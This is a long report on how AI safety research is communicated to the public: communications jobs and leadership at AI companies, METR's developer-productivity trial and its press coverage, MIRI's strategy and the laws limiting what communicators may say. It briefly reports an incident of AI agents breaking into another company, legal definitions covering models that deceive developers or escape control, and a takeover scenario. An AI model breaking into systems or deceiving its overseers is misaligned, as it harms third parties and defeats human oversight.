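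For OpenAI and Anthropic, the low estimate assumes that 5% of the 130 people last reported on their teams work mainly on research. At OpenAI, which had 50 of them, that would be two or three people, enough for the research communications lead and one or two managers. The high estimate assumes that both teams have doubled since then and that 20% of the staff work mainly on research, which matches the share of Anthropic's communications vacancies in April 2026 that had "Research" in the title. Google DeepMind's team size is unknown, so both estimates assume that it has half as many research communicators as the other two companies combined.

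About 35 other organizations in the census had ten or more people. This count excludes individual professors' research groups and combines the entries of organizations that appeared in both the technical and non-technical lists. The low estimate assumes one research communicator at half of these organizations, the high estimate assumes two at each, and both assume none at smaller organizations.

| Employers | Low assumptions | Low | High assumptions | High |
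|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 130 communications staff, 5% on research | 7 | 260 communications staff, 20% on research | 52 |
| Google DeepMind | Half the figure above | 3 | Half the figure above | 26 |
| About 35 nonprofits, institutes and other organizations | One post at every second organization | 18 | Two posts at each | 70 |
| Total | | 28 | | 148 |

There are between about 30 and 150 of these posts. The low estimate looks too low, because FAR.AI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety alone could account for nearly half of the 18 posts in its third row. The high estimate is generous because some of the 35 organizations are campaigns, funders or regulators that publish little research of their own, and few of those would need two people to explain it.

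The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If only 10% of communications staff at the three companies worked on research, the high figure would fall by 39. If the census missed half as many organizations as it counted, the high figure would rise by about 35. Adding other AI developers, such as Meta and xAI, would raise both ends of the range. But reaching thousands of jobs would take much bigger changes. Even 150 jobs would be only a quarter of the number of technical safety workers in the census.

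The number of vacancies matters more to someone looking for work. If people stay in these jobs for three years on average, which is another assumption, 30 to 150 posts would produce about 10 to 50 vacancies a year before any growth. These would be in several countries and at different levels of seniority, so any one applicant would suit only some of them.

### Demand and competition

AI companies were competing for experienced communicators in early 2026, according to Angelo, and some offered salaries of up to $400,000. They were worried about public opinion. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The companies often advertised for "storytelling" to win customers or explain how a product improves business results. Adobe, for example, wanted an "AI evangelist" to show how AI could help marketing departments.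 This is good evidence of demand for people who can improve a company's reputation, but much weaker evidence of demand for people who can explain an interpretability paper.

There is less evidence about the nonprofits. By April 2026, AI safety organizations and people who study their hiring had published a good deal about shortages of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and people to award grants, but much less about communicators. They did mention communication skills as a requirement for policy jobs, where staff write memos and explain technical matters to officials. There could still be an unreported shortage of communicators, since few organizations publish their hiring needs.

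Jobs in the field can evidently attract many applicants but few suitable ones. Anecdotal reports describe openings for generalists that draw hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the organization's expectations. Employers often have to choose between experienced outsiders who don't know the field and committed insiders with little work experience. FAR.AI told applicants for its head of communications post that it received many applications, yet it was willing to consider people who had launched products or started companies instead of working in communications.

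A writer who can read a technical paper critically and edit a researcher's draft may therefore have fewer serious competitors than the number of applications suggests, but proving those skills is harder. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, temporary training programs that were expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Many of the research programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants and select strongly for research skills. A good editor without a research background would have trouble getting in, and would miss the contacts and knowledge of the field that help fellows find jobs.

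AI itself could reduce the demand for writers. Axios reported that OpenAI's communications staff were already using ChatGPT in 2024 to find holes in arguments and tighten sentences. In 2025 Anthropic asked job applicants to confirm that they had not used AI in their applications. De Marigny said that if she wanted Claude to do the whole job, she would probably use Claude instead of hiring someone, and that people were still better at critical thinking and at judging a situation. Her team then grew to about 80. But models have improved a lot since she said this, so her comments and the team's growth are weak evidence of how many writers Anthropic will want in a few years.

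### Who the communications chief reports to

At Anthropic, de Marigny reports to the president, Daniela Amodei, and oversees the communications, editorial and brand teams. She was Anthropic's first communications employee and is its first chief communications officer. At OpenAI, Wong reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman, until she left at the end of January 2026. OpenAI did not name a successor until November.

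Lindsey Held Bolton, a vice president of communications, was initially going to lead OpenAI's communications team and report to the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). Rouch stepped down in April to focus on recovering from cancer, and Gary Briggs, a former head of marketing at Meta, temporarily replaced her, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By November, another executive, Chris Lehane, was leading the communications team.

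OpenAI also gave part of the work to its finance department. In July, ahead of a possible share sale, it hired Josh King as a vice president to run financial communications under the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months*. Brunswick Group, an outside firm, supported him.

OpenAI's first choice for the job was Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president and chief corporate affairs officer, who turned it down in the spring. People who knew her cited her high pay, her good relationship with Uber's chief executive and her family's home on the East Coast. OpenAI hired a recruitment firm over the summer. Three people told Forlini that few suitable candidates were willing and able to take such a high-pressure job. OpenAI said it wanted the right person and was in no hurry.

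Some candidates told OpenAI's representatives that the job was inherently hard because Altman and other executives could speak so freely in public, The Information reported. Altman made many appearances and seemed to set his own agenda. A higher salary would not solve this problem, which affects how research is presented as well as reputation, since a communicator who keeps a caveat in a research explainer can't do much when the chief executive leaves it out in an interview.

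OpenAI had also not decided how senior the post should be. Umoh (2026), in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*, reported that the new chief might report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, or to the chief marketing officer, a post that had no permanent holder. Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years, argued that the communications chief should work alongside top management, where they could act as an "early warning system for the enterprise".

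Reporting to marketing would have put the communications chief under someone whose main job is to win customers. A communications chief who objected to an appealing claim would have had to persuade the marketing chief first, though this would not have forced anyone to overstate a finding. Being one of the top executives gives the communications chief a better chance to hear about an awkward result early and argue for publishing it. It also brings the chief closer to the people whose reputations are at stake, so seniority alone does not guarantee candour.

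Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communications at Dartmouth College, told Forlini that OpenAI could certainly operate without a communications chief. He worried more that repeated controversies would make investors see the company as riskier and lower its value in a share sale. OpenAI had many controversies during the vacancy, including a court fight with Elon Musk and a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. No one can know how many of them a communications chief would have prevented or handled better.

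On November 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Hazelbaker after all, as chief corporate affairs officer. Her start date is in early December, and she will stay on the East Coast but spend time in San Francisco (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). She reports to Brockman, so the communications chiefs of both OpenAI and Anthropic now report to a president rather than the chief executive. OpenAI said that she would "deepen public understanding of AI and strengthen trust in its mission". The managers who explain safety research work with a research communications lead who is presumably at least one level below her, so a dispute over a caveat would have to go through several people before reaching Brockman.

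## First-hand accounts: how a technical paper becomes a public explanation

In July 2025 METR reported that AI tools had made a group of experienced programmers slower. It expected people to misread the result, and a month later it published an unusually detailed essay on how it had tried to prevent that (METR, 2025). The essay covers how METR chose a main claim, where it placed caveats and how it worded the title of one graph.

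Most people who have described this work in public are senior, speak for their employer, or both. Sasha de Marigny and Hannah Wong gave interviews while they ran communications at Anthropic and OpenAI, and other accounts appeared on the employers' websites. These people can explain their methods and admit mistakes, but a junior writer who lost an argument over a caveat would risk their job by saying so publicly. The lack of reported disputes is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

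### METR's trial of AI tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour to do their usual work, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

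The programmers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They could use any AI tool on 136 tasks, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use generative AI on the other 110. Because they defined each task before the coin toss, they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into several smaller ones.

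METR measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S would mean that AI saved time. The raw averages gave an S of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated S at 19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it.

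The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought the cut had been 20%. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings showed that programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. They called this part of the analysis speculative.

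### From the paper to one claim

METR could have led with the finding that AI had slowed these programmers down, or with the finding that they and the experts had badly overestimated its help. METR thought the overestimate was the firmer finding. The margin of error for the slowdown reached almost to zero but stayed far from everyone's predictions. The overestimate also seemed more likely to hold for other programmers and later tools.

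METR led with the slowdown anyway. Its staff were confident that they had measured it properly, and playing it down would have been right only if their own beliefs about AI were right. Many of them thought that AI was advancing fast and that the world was unprepared, and METR had recently published a graph of the rapid growth in the length of software tasks AI could complete. The slowdown was an awkward result for them, and they could have buried it and called that scientific caution. METR credits its freedom to publish to being an independent nonprofit with no profits or intellectual property to protect. But the temptation to bury this result had little to do with money, and it exists at any nonprofit whose staff hold strong views about AI.

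At METR, the people explaining the paper already knew it well. An outside writer would have had to interview the researchers first, asking, for instance, why they reported 19% rather than 34% and whether they expected the slowdown to last, and then check each sentence of the draft against the paper. ITPro's news story about the trial, *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, contains a harmless error that such a check would have caught. It describes the programmers as having at least five years of experience. In the paper, five years is the average time they had spent on the software project, and they had typically been software engineers for over a decade.

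METR tries to write the most accurate version it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report. It considered not writing short versions, since they can't include every caveat. But people find them useful, and if METR doesn't write them, someone who knows less about the research probably will.

METR found the main graph especially hard to title because it expected many people to see only the graph. The paper's title was accurate but didn't state the result, so readers would have filled in their own. METR considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", then started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and gradually added context to the title and subtitle: the programmers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the number of people and tasks. METR had learned the need for such context from its graph of task lengths, which many people took to cover all kinds of work. It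 had discussed that graph's limits at length in the paper, but wished it had been clearer about them in the blog post.

The trial paper has room for fuller caveats. Becker and colleagues wrote that the slowdown did not mean AI tools were useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to help in this one. Programmers starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might save a lot of time, and more skilled prompting might have produced a gain even on the projects in the trial.

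METR's essay does not describe sign-off or embargoes. The researchers thanked 26 reviewers for feedback on the experiment's design and on drafts of the paper, but that does not show that any of them had to approve it. Reuters published its story on July 10, the same day METR posted its summary, so the Reuters reporter had probably seen the paper early.

METR also posted a thread on X and released its data and code, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), and an economist carried out a statistical replication. In August METR addressed the apparent conflict with its earlier graph by giving some of the trial's tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human's review. This helps explain how AI could do well on automatically scored tasks and still slow these programmers down.

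### What the headlines kept and dropped

Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) kept the study's most important limits by putting "some experienced" in the headline and mentioning familiar code in the first sentence. Reuters later added that the researchers did not expect the same slowdown among junior engineers or people new to a project. Slashdot's *AI Slows Down Some Experienced Software Developers, Study Finds* (2025) reproduced that passage. Reuters also reported that most participants still used Cursor. Becker explained that programming with AI took less effort and that speed was not their only goal.

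Other headline writers were less careful. The Register's headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, includes both main findings but applies them to developers in general. eWeek's *Surprise* kept the 19% figure but left out the setting. IT Brew (2025) told readers that the tools might be slowing "you" down. Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the belief that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although METR had tested only programmers. TechCrunch's statement that AI tools may not speed up every developer is true but weaker than the finding.

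Several of these outlets printed METR's caveats in the article, where people who read only the headline would have missed them. IT Brew put them under the heading "Grain of salt", eWeek quoted the warning about future models, and ITPro explained that the result was a snapshot of one setting.

Researchers can also limit misreadings by declining to speculate, since a reporter might present their theory as a finding. When a writer for IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* asked why the programmers had misjudged their own speed, Nate Rush, one of the two lead authors, replied that this was something "our work does not fully speak to".

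A year later, in July 2026, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) was still presenting the result as news, under a headline that means "AI coding causes a 19% drop in developer efficiency". The arithmetic is also slightly wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer completes about 16% less per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 is about 0.84).

### Later evidence on AI and programming

By then METR had newer figures but had warned people not to rely on them. The figures came from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

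| Programmers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR (2026) was more concerned about the people and tasks missing from the data. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be left out, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures.

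Some people nevertheless shared the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) tried to correct this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*. In less than a year, readers had overgeneralized METR's research in both directions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and also found that the tools raised coding productivity. Software output rose by less, partly because people took longer to review code once their firms used AI agents.

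In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The 19% slowdown is now a historical measurement, so anyone explaining it should give the date first.

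### Researchers, a guest writer or a permanent team

When researchers explain their own work, as they do at METR, nobody has to relay the caveats to a writer who might misunderstand them. But researchers have less time to write and may not notice what puzzles an outsider.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, brought in the well-known blogger Scott Alexander to work on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. Alexander told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the scenario was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it. The AI Futures Project wrote that he volunteered to make it engaging, and that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." Alexander claimed less credit in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he described himself as a part-time volunteer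 who had not done even most of the writing and publicity.

Alexander had followed AI for over a decade, but he said he learned a huge amount from talking to the forecasters. A guest writer needs such conversations because a spreadsheet doesn't show which assumptions its makers doubt. Alexander wanted the events to "feel earned", as they would in good fiction. Telling a forecast this way makes it easier to follow but can also mislead readers, because each added detail makes the story more vivid and the whole sequence less likely.

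The title caused a similar problem. While the team was working, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the AI takeoff (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) from 2027 to 2028. Other members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Although Alexander disclosed all this, far more people will have seen the title than his explanation. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

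*Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) announced Anthropic's blog about AI and science. The blog includes practical guides for scientists and features on particular results, with enough detail for readers to understand both the science and what AI contributed. Anthropic has a permanent editorial team, but it also planned to publish features by its own researchers and guests.

A permanent editor sees many papers and, unlike a guest writer, can remember how readers misunderstood the last one. But the editor also depends on the company for a salary and the next assignment. Alexander had his own blog and audience, so he could publish an awkward fact about the project's title without much risk.

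### MIRI's communications strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years on technical AI safety, announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communications first. It wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, so its communicators campaign as well as explain. In the strategy MIRI published that May, Gretta Duleba, then the communications manager, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She declined because other groups already took that approach and she believed only the full message could win such a drastic policy.

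Duleba divided the team's output into "rock" content, such as books and explainers that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. Someone might hear a MIRI interview, look up an explainer and subscribe to the newsletter. She prioritized rock content, since interviews achieve little if curious people find nothing good to read afterwards.

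Palisade Research's outreach started with demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, but MIRI was not focusing on these. Duleba thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, it would be too late. She also did not want to make Eliezer Yudkowsky more famous. He was MIRI's best-known figure and already short of time and energy, and she hoped to find other spokespeople.

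Duleba's first recruits had to write extremely well, use only valid arguments and share MIRI's view of AI, and few people met all three conditions. Writers who agree can draft more quickly, but a team chosen for agreement may have nobody inclined to doubt the main claim. MIRI looked to technical readers to challenge it, and Duleba valued discussions with them as a way of "putting ourselves on trial".

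Howe described how the plan went in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. The team grew from two people to five, but it missed its target date for a new website after trouble with web developers, changes of strategy and many false starts on the text. The staff also disagreed about their readers. Senior people knew how clever insiders misunderstood MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and Duleba came to see this as a major obstacle to finishing anything. She interviewed people with varying knowledge of AI to learn how they responded, and a colleague tried services for testing messages quickly.

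MIRI's technical governance researchers began asking the writers to help finish papers. That went well, and the writers now join projects earlier. But some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, and they planned to publish sooner in 2025, even when not fully satisfied with the wording. METR would probably choose differently. It sees a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication but generally puts accuracy and rigour first, even if this reduces its influence.

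### Routes into the work

Stuart Ritchie came to Anthropic from academic psychology. As a doctoral student, he did research that helped to reveal the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the studies. He became a lecturer at King's College London, wrote for the Washington Post and Wired, and published *Science Fictions*, a book about fraud, bias and hype in science, according to Janklow & Nesbit UK's *Stuart Ritchie*. His social media profile lists his job as "Comms at Anthropic" and still describes him as a writer and podcaster on bad science. His team there has recruited for an economics writer. His background has prepared him well to recognize hype, but it isn't evidence of how often he is able to stop it.

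Mitchell Howe, who wrote MIRI's review of 2024, taught high school English before he joined. He had supported MIRI since its earliest days, and now monitors what the public understands about AI and how well MIRI's messages work, according to MIRI's *Mitchell Howe*. Avital Balwit worked in grantmaking for AI safety and biosecurity and was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An undated biography in the magazine Asterisk lists her as communications lead at Anthropic.

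Wong joined OpenAI from Apple in 2021. She told Axios that she looked for "T-shaped" people, good generalists with deep knowledge of one area. De Marigny talked to Axios about the people she wanted to hire rather than her earlier career.

Advice to newcomers differs on whether to learn the subject or the craft first. Probably Good suggests that people who want to work on a particular problem develop expertise in it, perhaps through a degree, while building their communication skills. A blog or student newspaper can provide writing samples. Duleba found it easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to explain great writing to someone who already shared MIRI's views. But she was hiring people to write introductory material. An editor of interpretability papers would need more technical knowledge from the start.

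### How communicators use AI

De Marigny told Axios in 2025 that Claude was "a prominent team member for everyone" at Anthropic. She said communications people are "sort of like BS detectors", and she wanted people to supply the history and knowledge of relationships that the model lacked.

Axios reported in 2024 that OpenAI staff asked ChatGPT to criticize a statement from a particular audience's point of view and to tighten sentences. Asking for criticism is fairly safe because the writer can ignore it if it's bad, but tightening is riskier because it can remove necessary qualifiers. In a sentence about METR's trial, for example, "experienced", "familiar" and "early-2025" look unnecessary, but the claim is false without them. Researchers have measured such errors in AI-written summaries, so someone still has to compare the shorter version with the paper.

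Both interviews are old by AI standards, and both companies sell the tools their staff praised. The programmers in METR's trial could each use AI on eight or nine tasks, on average, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Communicators may be no better at judging how much AI helps them, which is another reason for caution about their reports.

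## Laws, codes and contracts: what communicators may say

Suppose a frontier developer tests a new model's safeguards with 200 requests for help making a biological weapon. The safeguards block 196, and the model answers the other four with advice that experts judge dangerous. A communicator then drafts a sentence for the launch: "Our new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon."

Whether a false sentence is also unlawful, and who could stop its publication, depends on the writer's employer, because companies, government bodies and charities work under different laws. Contracts further limit what communicators may publish. Their actual publications can differ a lot from what these rules allow.

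### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong date.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The invented sentence falls under the ban. Most overstatements about AI do not, because they don't concern catastrophic risk. For example, the ban doesn't cover a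 false claim that a model doubles programmers' speed, though general laws against deceptive advertising may apply.

SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption to the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. A communicator who had heard only that the model "passed its tests" might honestly believe the sentence. But the duty falls on the company, which would struggle to call the sentence reasonable if its researchers had seen the four dangerous answers. The exemption gives communicators a good reason to check drafts with researchers and keep a record of the replies.

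The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million). That maximum is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

Changing the sentence to "Our safeguards block 98% of requests for help with biological weapons" would make it accurate about the test, but it could still mislead if the four requests that got through were the most dangerous ones. A safer draft would include the count, the experts' judgment that the four answers were dangerous, and what the company has done since.

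The company could not leave the subject out either. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and a system card can fulfil this duty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so nobody would expect them to print the four requests that worked.

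SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and it prohibits them from making materially false claims about following it. Someone therefore has to check a statement like "We followed our safety framework in full," which a communicator could easily write as a courtesy to colleagues.

Developers must report certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A press officer answering questions about the incident would need to know what the company had told the state.

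A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explanation of the law, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The required reports limit this problem, but companies don't have to give interviews or write blog posts. A cautious lawyer could well advise an executive not to answer a question about bioweapons, even though the good-faith exemption protects a careful answer.

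New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and define a large developer by its revenue rather than by the computing power it uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

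The New York attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could block one.

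### Before and after a share offering

US securities law restricts all kinds of publicity when a company plans to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares before it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After filing but before the registration takes effect, it may make spoken offers, but written offers must meet the rules for a prospectus, the document that tells investors about the company and its risks.

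The SEC interprets "offer" broadly. A flattering interview that raises interest in the company can count as one, even if nobody in it mentions shares. Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy before the company's 2004 share sale, and Google later added the whole text to its prospectus. In more serious cases, the SEC can delay a sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

When Anthropic announced its filing on October 26, it showed how little a company can publish (Anthropic, 2026). It named the type of share, the exchange and the trading symbol, and said it had not yet set the number of shares or their price. The rest of the notice was legal wording, and Anthropic gave no reason to buy the shares.

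During this time, SEC rules still allow a company to release the sort of factual business information it has regularly released before, if it is meant for customers rather than investors. A normal launch post about a model's safeguards would usually qualify, but the same text in a magazine profile about the coming share sale might not. A communicator who had never pitched such profiles would be unwise to start then.

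Anthropic's shares are now trading, and the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so some people who read its research posts now own part of the company.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted confidential IPO paperwork to the SEC, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

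A confidential submission does not count as a public filing, so OpenAI remains in the strictest stage, when it may gauge large investors' interest but not offer shares to the public. Altman's explanation was delicate because a chief executive who says he is delaying a share sale for safety is also telling future investors something attractive about the company.

Securities fraud rules apply before and after a company's listing. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact and misleading omissions in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four dangerous answers could meet that test if they might force the company to withdraw the model. The rule can apply to a blog post or social media thread as well as a financial report.

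Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars listed companies from giving important information to analysts or selected shareholders before everyone else. Its list of restricted recipients does not include journalists, so companies can brief them under embargo. But giving reporters early access to a finding that could move the share price is risky, because they could leak it or trade on it.

Securities law also encourages companies to disclose risks, since investors can sue over a prospectus that omits them. Anthropic's prospectus lists risks ranging from its conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). But the company still chooses how much to emphasize each risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the prospectus mentioned existential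 risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

### The UK civil service

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code is part of their terms of employment. Its four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must set out facts truthfully and correct errors as soon as possible, and they must not "deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others". A press officer at the institute who knew about the four dangerous answers could not write that the model was unable to help anyone.

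The Civil Service Code is broader than SB 53 because it covers every subject, including how well a model writes software. There is no fine for breaking it, but a department can discipline the person responsible. Civil servants who think they are being asked to breach the code can complain to their department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission.

The Government Communication Service, the professional body for government communicators, adds that publicity should be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical" and must not be party political. The institute could publish the result of the 200 tests and explain the government's policy on dangerous AI, but it could not add that the country would have been less safe under the opposition.

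Impartiality here means serving any elected government equally well, not staying neutral about the current government's policies, which press officers explain and defend. Their position is therefore closer to a company communicator's than the code's language suggests, since ministers decide which policies to promote and often when to announce them. Civil servants also must not release official information without permission. A press officer who thought a minister's announcement overstated a test could object internally but could not send the test results to a reporter.

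### Nonprofits in the United States

A charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can freely publish research and give its opinion on it. It may try to influence legislation only if this is "no substantial part" of its activities, and it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office.

Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a spending test instead. They may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly spending on charitable work, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year could use:

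$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000

It could spend at most a quarter of this, or $100,000, on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a tax on the excess and can lose its tax-exempt status if it does so repeatedly.

A research explainer about the 200 tests would not count towards the charity's lobbying limits. Sending it to a senator's office with a request to vote for a particular safety bill would normally be lobbying. Publishing it with the words "Call your senator and ask for a yes vote" would also be lobbying, and would count towards the smaller limit. Adding "Vote out Senator Smith" would break the ban on campaigning, however little the charity spent on it.

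Under an exception for nonpartisan research, a charity may take a position on a bill in a report that sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds, as long as the report does not directly urge them to act. This gives the charity a practical reason to keep its caveats. MIRI, which wants governments to stop frontier AI development, has to distinguish argument from lobbying more carefully than FAR.AI does when it summarizes a technical paper.

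These rules don't ensure that a charity's claims are accurate. The tax rules on lobbying would allow a false but nonpartisan explainer, and SB 53 imposes no duty on a charity outside California's definition of a frontier developer. The charity's reputation with other researchers probably does more to keep its claims accurate.

### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Most people who work at AI developers sign confidentiality terms that forbid them to reveal unpublished research, customer data or plans. A communicator could not tell a friend at a newspaper about the four dangerous answers before the company published them. These terms usually still apply after someone leaves the company.

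A non-disparagement clause goes further, because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong clauses of this kind, and that those who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from mentioning the clause. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

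Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers, and released people from it unless the company had made the same promise to them. That summer, Anthropic said it had used such clauses in some severance agreements and was removing them from its standard terms.

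Under the old OpenAI terms, a former communicator could have risked a lot of money by calling the invented sentence on the company's website misleading, even if the system card had already disclosed the four failures. Former employees regained the right to criticize the company when it withdrew the clauses, but they must still keep its secrets, and those who hope for another job in this small field may keep quiet anyway.

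Whistleblower laws override confidentiality in some cases. California's SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they may report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, a list that does not include journalists.

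The act protects employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary press officer may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from its coverage, which excludes freelance writers and outside public relations firms. Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

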